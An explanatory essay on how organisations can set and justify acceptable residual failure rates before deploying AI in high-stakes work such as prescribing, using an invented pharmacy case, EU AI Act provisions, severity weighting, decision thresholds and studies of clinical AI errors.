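# Setting acceptable residual failure rates before deploying AI in high-stakes work

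## What a residual failure rate is and who has to set one

An AI system that reads scans, drafts court filings or checks prescriptions will sometimes make errors that its safeguards miss. Its residual failure rate is how often it fails, per case or per unit of use, with all safeguards in place. Aviation engineers have worked to numerical limits on failure rates for decades. Organisations that use AI for high-stakes work must now set such limits too, mostly without an agreed figure to start from. They need an acceptance criterion, which is a rule fixed before testing that defines which results allow release.

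### The basic terms and an invented case

A hypothetical pharmacy service handles 200,000 repeat-prescription requests a year, in which patients ask for more of a medicine they already take. Pharmacists currently decide these requests, but the service is considering buying software that would decide them without human review.

A failure is a wrong decision, such as approving a refill that the software should have stopped. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a blood thinner in the home of someone who has just started a second drug that interacts with it. Harm is the injury, such as a bleed, and severity is how bad the injury is (a bruise or a stroke). Exposure is how many people face the hazard and how often, for instance one patient requesting a refill every month for years. Residual risk is the probability and severity of the harm that remains after safeguards are in place, such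 as the bleeds that still happen with the interaction alert on.

Failures often cause no harm. For example, a patient given the wrong box of medicine may notice the mistake and return it unharmed. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a failure rate is only one part of risk.

The invented service sorts its failures into three severity classes:

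| Severity class | Pharmacists, rate | Pharmacists, per year | Unreviewed software, rate | Unreviewed software, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.9% | 1,800 | 0.5% | 1,000 |
| Moderate | 0.095% | 190 | 0.08% | 160 |
| Severe | 0.005% | 10 | 0.02% | 40 |
| All failures | 1.0% | 2,000 | 0.6% | 1,200 |

The software makes 800 fewer errors a year than the pharmacists, but 30 more that are severe. Whether that is a good trade depends on the severity weights, which are the relative importance the service gives to each class of error.

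### A rate needs a denominator

The software's severe failure rate is 0.02% per request, or one request in 5,000. At current volume, that is 40 severe failures a year, about one every nine days. If the software's convenience doubles the number of requests, the yearly count will rise to 80 even though the rate per request hasn't changed. If failures were random, a patient who sends a request every month would have roughly a 1 in 400 chance of at least one severe failure in a year. But failures are probably not random, because software that misreads a combination of drugs once will likely misread it again, so a small group of patients would face much of the risk.

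The choice of unit can also change which system looks safer. If two self-driving cars each crash once in 100,000 hours, but one averages 60 miles an hour on motorways and the other 15 in town, they have the same crash rate per hour, but the town car's rate per mile is four times higher. Aviation uses hours, and Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, give the limit for a safety-critical function such as flight control as a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per hour of operation. To apply that limit to prescriptions, someone would first have to decide what counts as an hour of prescribing.

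Rare conditions make the problem worse. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so uncommon in the general population that an app that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. If 2 moles in every 1,000 were melanomas, this second app would misjudge only 0.2% of moles but miss every melanoma.

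Sometimes a failure rate has no denominator. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, cites a database of more than 2,293 incidents in which AI hallucinations, such as fictitious cases, turned up in legal work. That count gives no failure rate without the number of AI-assisted filings. When software searches a fixed set of documents, the share it misses has a known denominator. Williams thinks a generated brief has none, because it is a single piece of writing and a verdict on it does not carry over to the next one. That seems too strong. A court could define a task, sample a few hundred briefs and count those with an invented citation, and Williams's own call for shared error metrics presupposes something similar. Omissions are harder to count because nothing on the page reveals a missing precedent, so whoever counts the failures has to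 redo the research.

### Why zero is rarely available

A clean test result can't establish that failures never happen, because testers can try only a finite number of inputs and users keep producing new ones. Levy and Perl cite work in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 percent even after minor changes in syntax.

Reducing one kind of error also increases another. Prescription software that rejects every request will never approve a dangerous one, but it will leave 200,000 requests unmet. A melanoma detector that flags every mole will miss no melanomas, but it is useless to a clinic. European lawmakers accepted this in the AI Act, which provides for controls on "risks that cannot be eliminated".

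A manager who declines to name a tolerable rate still accepts one. If the invented service switches the software on as it stands, it accepts 40 severe failures a year. If it leaves the software off, it accepts 10 severe failures and 190 moderate ones. Because nobody wrote the figure down, nobody can argue with it or notice when the rate gets worse.

### Four choices behind "accurate enough"

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues break the question of whether a model is accurate enough into four choices, using melanoma detection as their running example. They call these choices "techno-normative" because each is a value judgment made through a technical setting.

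The developer first picks a metric. Accuracy counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad. Recall is the share of real melanomas that the system finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. A developer could instead penalize one kind of error more heavily than the other, but that assumes a patient's death and the efficiency of a health system can be measured on one scale, which some ethicists deny.

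Another choice is whether to merge several metrics into one. The popular F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). A detector with precision 0.5 and recall 0.9 scores 0.64, and so does one with precision 0.9 and recall 0.5, although the first misses a tenth of all melanomas and the second misses half. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues favour separate reporting because it lets outsiders see such differences, although it requires a separate threshold for each metric. In the prescription table, likewise, the software's overall rate of 0.6% looks like progress but hides a fourfold rise in severe failures.

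Someone then has to measure the system's failure rate. The test set should resemble the people on whom the system will be used, which is difficult to achieve. A developer can balance a test set by sex and by ethnicity and still include too few Black women to measure how well the system works for them. Several photographs from one patient, or images from an unfamiliar camera, can also distort the score. Developers often estimate the remaining uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the test set many times from the available data and measuring how much the result varies.

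The threshold is set last, and it depends on the job. If the detector replaces a dermatologist's yearly check-up, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues would require it to outperform dermatologists. If it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, a lower level of performance may be enough. If the AI performs a wholly new procedure, there is no existing one to compare it with, so somebody has to judge the harms directly. When the AI is compared with people, someone must still decide whether it has to match the average practitioner or the best one. A limit of 1% means little until someone specifies what it is a percentage of and which people it is measured on.

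### Who decides

Under the AI Act, the provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work. Providers make most of the four choices, but deployers decide whether to use the product, on how many cases, and with how much checking.

Levy and Perl want a public authority to set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs over which it must hold. Engineers would then test whether the system stays below that limit. The scheme is attractive because it separates the value judgement from the measurement. A provider that chooses its own limit after seeing its results can always pass. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue, in effect, that uniform thresholds cannot work across uses as different as those the AI Act covers. The two positions conflict less than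 they appear to, since a regulator could set a figure for repeat prescriptions without setting one for exam grading. But it would have to set these figures task by task, which took decades in aviation.

Where no authority or provider supplies a usable residual failure rate, the professional using the tool has to set one. Since June 2026 New York has had a model rule, which individual judges may adopt, requiring anyone who uses AI in a filing, including people without a lawyer, to understand the tool's "capabilities and limitations" and review the output carefully. Williams points out that nobody can meet this duty properly without evidence on how often a tool fails, how badly, and how likely someone is to catch the failure, and that for legal work this evidence mostly doesn't exist. A lawyer who spends ten minutes checking a brief instead of an hour is therefore setting a residual failure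 rate without being able to know what it is. Legal aid programmes, meanwhile, have instructions to track their own error rates.

The people exposed to the failures seldom choose the acceptable rate. The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. It also requires deployers of high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III to inform people if those systems make or help make decisions about them. Patients would therefore get no notice under this second clause if the prescription software counted as high-risk solely because it was a medical device. Neither clause requires anyone's agreement.

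### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act imposes its accuracy and risk duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes areas such as education and law enforcement. It can also qualify because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs third-party assessment under the product laws listed in Annex I. Many medical devices qualify this way.

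The European Commission's *Article 9* text requires risk management measures that leave the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, at a level that "is judged to be acceptable". It doesn't specify who judges this or on what scale, though in practice the provider has to do it. Providers must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for the remaining risks, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. They must also test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so the Act requires a numerical threshold but doesn't specify its value.

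The European Commission's *Article 15* text is no more specific. It calls for "an appropriate level of accuracy" and obliges providers to declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use. Accuracy here means how well the system does its intended job, not only its share of correct answers. In the preamble, the European Commission's *Recital 74* ties the appropriate level to the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which changes over time and sets no limit on harm. One legal analysis, *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, connects acceptable residual risk with ALARP, the principle of keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable. A provider can use that principle to argue that its residual risk is acceptable, but it doesn't supply a figure.

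Deployers have more practical duties under Article 26. They must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months in most cases. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend its use and alert the provider or distributor and the authorities. The article doesn't require deployers to set their own tolerable failure rate, but without one they will have trouble recognising when to suspend the system.

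Harmonised standards are voluntary technical documents that give providers who follow them a presumption of compliance. The Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on subjects including risk management and accuracy, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The draft on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to the scope in *AI Risk Management* (2026) from DIN, the German standards institute. DIN lists the draft as open for public comment in Germany until 11 November 2026. The separate draft on accuracy and robustness sets "high-level horizontal requirements", according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (2025).

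More drafting time probably won't change this. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe that European standards bodies tend to avoid hard normative questions, that the uses are too varied, and that scientists have no consensus on acceptable error rates across fields. They expect standards to cover procedure and leave the substantive choices to providers and, ultimately, to enforcement agencies. Galisai (2026) proposes general standards for process and evidence, with separate profiles that set thresholds for each sector. That looks like the more plausible way to get actual numbers, because people in one sector at least share an idea of what a serious failure is.

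None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the standards were late. They will apply to systems that are high-risk under Annex III from 2 December 2027, and to those that are high-risk under Annex I from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market or in service by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 where product law protects people at least as well (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If the prescription software is a medical device, its buyer could therefore be without an AI Act duty on accuracy until August 2028,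 and possibly longer.

### The candidate criteria

The deployer therefore has to choose a criterion, and the options lead to different conclusions from the same table. If the criterion is matching the human baseline, meaning the measured failure rate of people doing the same task under comparable conditions, the software passes on all failures together (0.6% against 1.0%) but fails on severe ones (0.02% against 0.005%). Positive risk balance requires the software to cause less harm overall than the pharmacists it replaces, so the result depends on the severity weights. Benefit-risk analysis, which medical device makers know from the risk management standard ISO 14971, weighs the remaining harm against the system's benefits to those exposed to it. A fixed limit caps the failure rate or the risk regardless of how well the pharmacists perform, while ALARP requires further reductions until the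 next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It does not supply a criterion, so its writer still has to choose one and defend it.

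## Defining failures and weighting them by harm

All of these criteria depend on counting failures, and "a wrong decision" is too vague a definition for that. Suppose the prescription software approves a refill of blood pressure tablets for a patient whose blood test is three weeks overdue. Pharmacists could disagree about whether that is a failure, because some would call it normal practice as long as someone sends a reminder. If the service hasn't decided before the software's test results arrive, whoever grades them will have to decide, perhaps already knowing which answer lets the software pass.

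A usable definition of failure states what the judges look at, who they are and how many of them must agree. The invented service could have two pharmacists each read the full patient record, without knowing whether a colleague or the software made the decision, and count the decision as a failure if both would reverse it. It could instead count a failure if at least one would reverse it, which would probably give a higher rate. Either rule can work if the service writes it down before testing and applies it to pharmacists and software alike.

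### Noticing a problem or getting it right

A real system that does similar work shows how much the definition of failure matters. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) gave the coded health records of 277 patients in north-west England to gpt-oss-120b, a language model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The model had to find medication problems that needed action and propose what to do. A clinician then checked its answers.

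The model flagged all 206 patients in whom the clinician found problems, and 12 of the 71 who had none. If only wrong flags count as failures, its failure rate was 4.3% (12 of 277 patients). But it handled only 130 patients fully correctly, either by identifying every problem and proposing the right action or by correctly leaving the patient alone. Counting the other 147 as failures raises the rate to 53.1%. The first figure suits a clinic where a pharmacist reopens the record after every flag. The invented service would need to use the second, because its software is meant to act alone.

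The choice of judge also affected the score. The clinician saw the model's answers while reviewing and agreed with its flags in 95.7% of patients. But when Normand and colleagues ran the model ten times on each patient, its flags varied enough that they would expect a new run to match the clinician only 87.8% of the time. They treat the difference of 7.9 percentage points as a minimum estimate of how much anchoring, the pull of an answer the judge has already seen, raised the score. Historical records could not replace a judge, because patients' medication changed within three months about as often after reviews that staff had coded as finding a problem (30.8%) as after those coded as finding none (30.2%).

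### A census of three AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note that the clinician signs. In August 2026, Fox, Markham and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes for *One note in three*. They used 57 recorded British consultations between real clinicians and actors, 45 American ones and 40 that they wrote themselves. The scribes produced 565 notes.

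An AI model went through every note twelve times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 passed its own filter for importance. Two models from different companies, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then checked each of these against the full transcript, with instructions to refute the error if they defensibly could. A third model settled disagreements. The 618 errors that survived affected 177 notes, or 31.3%. Some were alarming. Two scribes reported physical examinations in telephone consultations. One halved a dose of paracetamol, and one recorded a definite aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain whose answer about allergies was inaudible.

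Fox and colleagues then tested their own method. They had Claude review 115 of the notes again, containing 1,295 possible errors, using the same model, evidence and settings but a more lenient instruction. This time, Claude was to uphold anything a reasonable reviewer would ask to have fixed before the note was filed, including small or debatable points.

| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
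|---|---|---|
| Claude, told to refute | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, told to refute | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, told to refute | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude, told to keep what a reviewer would correct | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The share of notes with a failure therefore rose from 28% to 97%, although the notes were the same. The lenient review upheld all 134 errors that the panel had upheld and added 889. Some of the difference came from complaints about text under the wrong heading, of which the panel upheld 4.3% and the lenient reviewer 88.5%. The share of possible errors upheld was 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best under the strict standard, but 1.2 times as high under the lenient one, and two of the scribes swapped places in the ranking.

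Fox and colleagues do not treat either figure as the true rate. Some evidence suggests that clinicians are closer to the lenient end. A physician on the research team and an independent clinician reviewed 13 errors that the panel had rated important but not counted, and judged all of them genuine. However, they also accepted nearly everything else they reviewed, so it is hard to know what they would have rejected. The scribes also had no patient records to work from, and records might have prevented invented names, sexes and dates. Excluding those errors lowers the headline rate from 31.3% to 24.8%.

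A supplier can lower its reported error rate by narrowing what counts as an error. NHS England requires organisations adopting a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions but, according to Fox and colleagues, sets no standard for producing it. A buyer should ask for the reviewers' instructions as well as the rate, and preferably repeat the review on its own cases. A broad definition of error is little help for a release decision if it fails almost every note, while a narrow one leaves out errors that clinicians consider real. It is better to count errors broadly and then grade each one by the harm it could do.

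### Sorting failures by severity

Medicine already has scales for grading harm. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) gives an overview of them, including the World Health Organization's scale, which runs from no harm through mild, moderate and severe harm to death, and a similar one from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Both are for grading harm that has already happened. A service that has not yet released its software has no outcomes to grade, so it must estimate the harm each failure could have caused. The Dean and Barber scale for medication errors is based on such estimates.

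Harm classes need boundaries worded so that two graders apply them the same way. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) gives a WHO definition under which severe harm produces symptoms, requires life-saving or other major treatment, and shortens life expectancy or causes major lasting damage. A stroke after a missed drug interaction meets this definition, but a day's delay in getting antihistamines does not.

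Graders will still disagree, and the rule for settling disagreements can change the totals. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* had clinicians rate dangerous medical advice and used the more severe grade where two of them differed. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) counted an error as severe only if all three physicians had said so, and otherwise moved it down a class. A failure that two physicians call severe and one calls moderate would be severe under the first rule and moderate under the second. The second rule guards against one alarmist grader, but a service deciding whether to release software should probably favor the first, because patients bear the harm of a missed severe failure.

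Studies that grade AI errors by harm have reached very different results. Normand and colleagues had a clinician grade 178 failures by the likely outcome if nobody checked the model's recommendation. The clinician expected no harm from 48.3%, mild harm from 43.5% and moderate harm from 7.5%. One failure was potentially severe because the model advised stopping verapamil at once without identifying that the patient took it to control heart rate. In Fox and colleagues' scribe census, 476 of the 617 graded errors were critical, meaning they could plausibly change care or safety. But the researchers graded only the errors that had survived their filters, which had already removed most of the trivial ones, so the difference doesn't show that scribes are more dangerous than medication reviewers.

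There is less evidence on the severity of errors outside medicine. Williams cites research in which commercial legal search tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to 17–33% of queries, but notes that such studies don't grade the errors by severity, so a wrong page number can count the same as a missed precedent that decides the case.

An ungraded rate can also hide differences between systems. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), a study of open-weight language models, borrows a formula from earthquake science:

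log₁₀ N(M ≥ m) = a − bm

Here N is the number of errors with severity m or higher, a reflects the total number of errors, and b describes how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises. If b is 1, N falls to a tenth with each extra point of severity. If b is 0.5, N falls only to nearly a third, so the worst errors are much more common. Models with similar accuracy can differ in b. But 17 of the 21 severity distributions in the study did not follow the exponential curve that the formula implies, so a deployer is safer counting the errors in each class separately than relying on b alone.

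### Two directions of error

The service also needs to separate false positives from false negatives. If the software is meant to catch dangerous refills, a false negative is a dangerous refill that it approves, and a false positive is a safe one that it stops. False positives are often less harmful, but a patient who can't get insulin over a long weekend may end up in hospital. The service should therefore grade errors of both kinds by severity.

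Failures can also be divided into commission (doing something harmful) and omission (leaving out something necessary). Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four specialised clinical tools on 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Physicians had rated 4,249 possible actions in these cases. Following a system's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing at all could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. A test that counted only harmful advice would have missed most of the severe errors and given a perfect score to a system that never recommended anything. The exact share of omissions is less certain, because the automatic grader often treated an action as missing when the answer only implied it.

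*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) found that more common types of error can be less severe. The researchers gave eight acted consultations to seven scribes and had four doctors grade the errors from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal). Omissions made up 83.8% of all errors, but only 5.3% of them scored 4 or more, compared with 18.8% of hallucinations, which are details with no basis in the recording. Because omissions were so common, they still accounted for 60% of the serious errors. A small Japanese study of AI-written discharge summaries, *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, also found that invented content tended to be serious. Of its 19 hallucinations, 10 were major errors, including five of the six fabrications. A manager who reduced only the most common errors, or only the type that is worst on average,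 could leave much of the harm in place.

### Expected harm

To combine frequency with severity, the service gives each class a weight and adds up the results:

H = r₁w₁ + r₂w₂ + r₃w₃

H is the expected harm per request, r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rates of minor, moderate and severe failures, and each w is the weight of the corresponding class. H is measured in minor failures, so a weight of 1,000 for severe failures means that one severe failure counts as much as 1,000 minor ones. Medical device makers often place rate and severity in a grid, called a risk matrix, instead of multiplying them.

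Suppose the invented service chooses weights of 1, 20 and 1,000. Over a year of 200,000 requests, the totals are:

| Severity class | Weight | Pharmacists | Unreviewed software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 1,800 × 1 = 1,800 | 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 |
| Moderate | 20 | 190 × 20 = 3,800 | 160 × 20 = 3,200 |
| Severe | 1,000 | 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 | 40 × 1,000 = 40,000 |
| Total | | 15,600 | 44,200 |

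The software makes 40% fewer errors than the pharmacists but does nearly three times as much weighted harm. Per request, H is 0.078 for the pharmacists and 0.221 for the software. If nothing else changed, the supplier would have to cut the software's severe failures from 40 a year to 11 for it to do less weighted harm than the pharmacists.

The result depends mostly on the weight of 1,000 for severe failures, so the service should check how low that weight could go before the ranking changed. The software makes 800 fewer minor failures and 30 fewer moderate ones, worth a total of 800 + (30 × 20) = 1,400 points. It also makes 30 more severe failures, so it is the less harmful choice only if each severe failure is worth less than 1,400 / 30, or about 47 points.

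That figure assumes a moderate failure has a weight of 20. The software has 30 more severe failures and 30 fewer moderate ones, so the break-even weight for a severe failure is always 26.7 more than the weight of a moderate one. If the service thought a moderate failure was as bad as 100 minor ones, it would prefer the software as long as it gave a severe failure a weight below about 127.

### From weights to a decision threshold

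Weights also determine what threshold to choose for the many systems that act when an estimated probability is high enough. Suppose the prescription software estimates the probability p that a refill is dangerous. Let L be the loss from stopping a safe refill and P the harm avoided by stopping a dangerous one. The software should stop the refill if the expected gain, pP, is greater than the expected loss, (1 − p)L, which is true whenever p is above the threshold t = L / (L + P). *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives this rule for the equivalent decision about treating a patient.

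A 5% threshold implies that a missed case is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary intervention, as *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains. At 2%, the ratio is 49 to 1. If the invented service treated a wrongly stopped refill as a minor failure and a wrongly approved one as severe, its weights would make the wrong approval 1,000 times as bad. The threshold would then be 1/1,001, so the software would have to stop any refill with more than about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous.

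The same calculation can also work out the ratio from the threshold. A supplier that sets its product to stop refills at 5% has built in a ratio of 19 to 1, even if nobody there considered it. A buyer who thinks the ratio should be 1,000 to 1 can raise the problem before testing begins.

Decision curve analysis uses the same ratio to compare systems. It calculates a system's net benefit, which *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* gives as:

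NB = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and n is the number of cases. The last term converts false positives into the same unit as true positives. The analyst then plots net benefit over a range of thresholds and compares the system with acting on every case and with acting on none.

The counts from Normand and colleagues show why the second comparison isn't enough. Their model flagged all 206 patients with problems and 12 without. Flagging everyone would have caught the same 206, but with 71 false positives instead of 12. At a threshold of 50%, where both errors count equally, the model's advantage over flagging everyone is equivalent to 213 more true positives per 1,000 patients. At 5%, where missing a problem is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary review, the advantage falls to 11, and the model is barely better than reviewing everybody. However,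 the researchers deliberately included many high-risk patients, and the model would prevent more needless reviews in an ordinary population.

Since the right threshold is uncertain, an analyst should test several plausible ones. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) argues for averaging results over the relevant interval, such as 5% to 20%, instead of over every possible threshold. That interval corresponds to ratios between 19 to 1 and 4 to 1. The basic formula treats all missed cases as equally bad, so the invented service would need the weighted sum, or an extension to several outcome categories, to distinguish a missed interaction that causes a rash from one that causes a stroke.

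### One total or a ceiling for each class

A weighted total allows good performance in one class of failure to make up for bad performance in another. This is useful when the failures are similar, since few people would object to a few more delayed refills in exchange for fewer wrong doses. But it also allows preventing enough delayed refills to make up for causing a stroke, which many people would reject no matter how many refills were involved.

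Alternatively, the service could set a separate ceiling for each class of failure. If it used the pharmacists' rates as ceilings, the software would meet those for minor and moderate failures but exceed the one for severe failures. It would stay switched off, and nobody would need to decide how many delayed refills equal a stroke. Patients could also understand this rule more easily than a total of 44,200 points.

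But ceilings can reject systems that are clearly better. A second product might cause 5 severe failures a year, compared with the pharmacists' 10, and 200 moderate ones, compared with their 190. It would exceed the moderate ceiling, although preventing five severe failures surely outweighs causing ten more moderate ones. Ceilings also give a supplier no reason to reduce severe failures further once its product has passed.

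Using both seems best for high-stakes work. The service could set a firm ceiling on severe failures and use a weighted total to compare the products that pass. The service would still need weights for minor and moderate failures, but a disagreement over whether a moderate failure counts as much as 10 or 20 minor ones is much easier to accept than one over the value of a life.

### Where weights can come from

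Governments have published weights for some kinds of harm. *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (FMCSA, 2026), from the US regulator of trucks and buses, uses a scale on which a minor injury is worth 0.003 of a life, a moderate one 0.047, a severe one 0.266 and a fatal one 1. A severe injury counts for about 89 minor ones. DOT, the US Department of Transportation, currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million, which makes a minor injury worth about $43,000 and a severe one about $3.8 million. One advantage of these figures is that nobody chose them to help an AI product pass. However, they describe crash injuries, and a "severe" prescription failure may not match a "severe" crash injury.

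Professionals can also supply the weights. Draper and colleagues had doctors grade the errors, then chose two formulas to turn the grades into scores. The linear score is the grade itself, so a fatal error counts only five times as much as an irrelevant one, which is hard to defend. The exponential score, eʷ − e for an average grade of w, is 0 for an irrelevant error, 4.67 for a negligible one and 146 for a fatal one. That is more sensible, but a fatal error still counts only about 31 times as much as a negligible one.

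Some published weights serve another purpose. Wu and colleagues weighted mild, moderate and severe harm 1:8:24 after searching for weights that could change slightly with little effect on their ranking of AI systems. This is a reasonable way to build a stable ranking, but it gives a pharmacy no reason to believe that 24 mild errors are as bad as one severe one. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) weights the errors of AI voice agents at 10 for threats to life, 5 for fraud or financial loss and 1 for poor service, but also reports unweighted error rates, so readers can apply their own weights.

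The people exposed to the failures also have a strong claim to be consulted. In an example from *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, a guideline team consults a patient group before deciding that people who have had a heart attack should get more aggressive treatment if their 30-day risk of death is above 2%. That threshold implies a ratio of 49 to 1. A pharmacy could ask its patients how many late refills they would accept to avoid one serious bleed. Their answers would vary, but a range is enough for the next step.

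### Are the weights arbitrary?

Choosing the weights takes judgement, but so does using a plain error rate, which gives every failure a weight of 1 and is probably the least defensible choice. The service can check how much the weights matter with a sensitivity analysis, repeating the calculation with different weights to see whether its decision changes.

| Minor : moderate : severe | Source of the weights | Pharmacists | Software |
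|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | Plain error count | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| 1 : 8 : 24 | Wu and colleagues | 3,560 | 3,240 |
| 1 : 3.7 : 31 | Draper and colleagues, exponential | about 2,820 | about 2,840 |
| 1 : 15.7 : 88.7 | FMCSA | about 5,660 | about 7,050 |
| 1 : 20 : 1,000 | Invented service | 15,600 | 44,200 |

The third row assumes that minor, moderate and severe failures correspond to grades 2, 3 and 5. If severe failures were grade 4 instead, the software would be better by a wide margin.

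The ranking changes with the weights, so the service can't claim that its choice of weights makes no difference. But it no longer has to defend the exact figure of 1,000. With a moderate weight of 20, it only has to decide whether a severe failure is worse than 47 minor ones. If "severe" means strokes and major bleeds, and "minor" means refills that arrive a day late, most patients would presumably say yes. Anyone who prefers the software would have to argue explicitly that it isn't worse.

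Changing the harm weights can affect whether a system meets a required limit more than it affects how systems rank. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) tested methods for deciding which AI answers to questions about medical images are reliable enough to use. Changing the weights for low, moderate and high harm from 1:1:1 to 1:3:9 barely changed the ranking of the methods. On one dataset, however, it roughly halved the share of answers that could be accepted with an error rate of at most 20%, while on another that share rose slightly. A service deciding whether a product passes should therefore test different weights at the limit it will actually use, even if the ranking of products looks stable.

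The boundaries between classes deserve the same treatment. At weights of 20 and 1,000, moving one failure from severe to moderate removes 980 points, almost as many as all of the software's minor failures add in a year. If a new grading rule moved 30 of the software's 40 severe failures down a class and left the pharmacists' grades unchanged, the software's total would drop from 44,200 to 14,800, below the pharmacists' total. The service should therefore calculate the totals twice, once using the more severe grade wherever graders disagree and once using the less severe one. If the software passes only with the less severe grades, the service has good reason to keep it switched off until the graders have re-examined the disputed cases.

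Even careful grading measures potential harm, which may not match what happens to patients. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* describes an AI system for primary care that appeared to reduce diagnostic and treatment errors in an early study. In a later randomised trial, essentially the same system improved treatment plans but did not significantly reduce the number of patients whose treatment had failed after 14 days.

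## Measuring human error and choosing which human to match

The hypothetical pharmacy example assumes we know how many severe failures the pharmacists make. A real service would have to measure that number, and the result could vary severalfold depending on the method used.

### Four ways to count mistakes

In double reading, a second professional repeats the task without seeing the first answer, and someone counts the disagreements. Abujudeh and colleagues (2010), in *Abdominal and pelvic computed tomography (CT) interpretation*, tried this with three experienced radiologists, who reread scans that they or their colleagues had already reported. The new report differed in a major way from a colleague's in 26% of cases, and from the radiologist's own earlier report in 32%. These aren't quite error rates, because a disagreement doesn't show who was wrong and some scans are ambiguous. Double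 reading also misses any mistake that both readers make, such as when two pharmacists rely on the same outdated list of drug interactions.

In record review, experts examine the full files of a sample of past cases. The *PRACtICe Study* (Avery and colleagues, 2012) had pharmacists review the records of 1,777 patients at English general practices. They found prescribing or monitoring errors in 4.9% of 6,048 prescription items, and severe errors in about one item in 550. Reviewers can't find what nobody wrote down, such as an allergy the patient never mentioned. They may also judge a decision more harshly if they know it ended badly.

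Seeded test cases are cases with known answers that a tester slips into the work. They are the best way to measure how people handle rare hazards, but they find only the kinds of error that the tester thought of. They can also overstate people's accuracy if hazards are more common in the test than in real work. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Similarly, pharmacists would probably catch a larger share of dangerous requests in a test where half the requests were dangerous than they do in ordinary work.

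Incident reports are the cheapest source and usually the worst for a baseline, because people report only the errors they notice and are willing to admit. Classen and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured*, compared several methods on the same 795 hospital records. A structured record review found 354 cases of harm to patients, while voluntary reporting found four.

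### What the rates look like

Because of these differences, no profession has a single error rate. Brady (2017), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, gives an estimated day-to-day error rate of 3–5% of the studies radiologists report, and notes that many targeted studies have found much higher rates. The 26% and 32% above came from a targeted study of complicated scans, in which a different recommendation could count as a major discrepancy. A hospital comparing an AI system with "the radiologist error rate" could therefore choose 3% or 30%, and that choice could determine whether the system passes.

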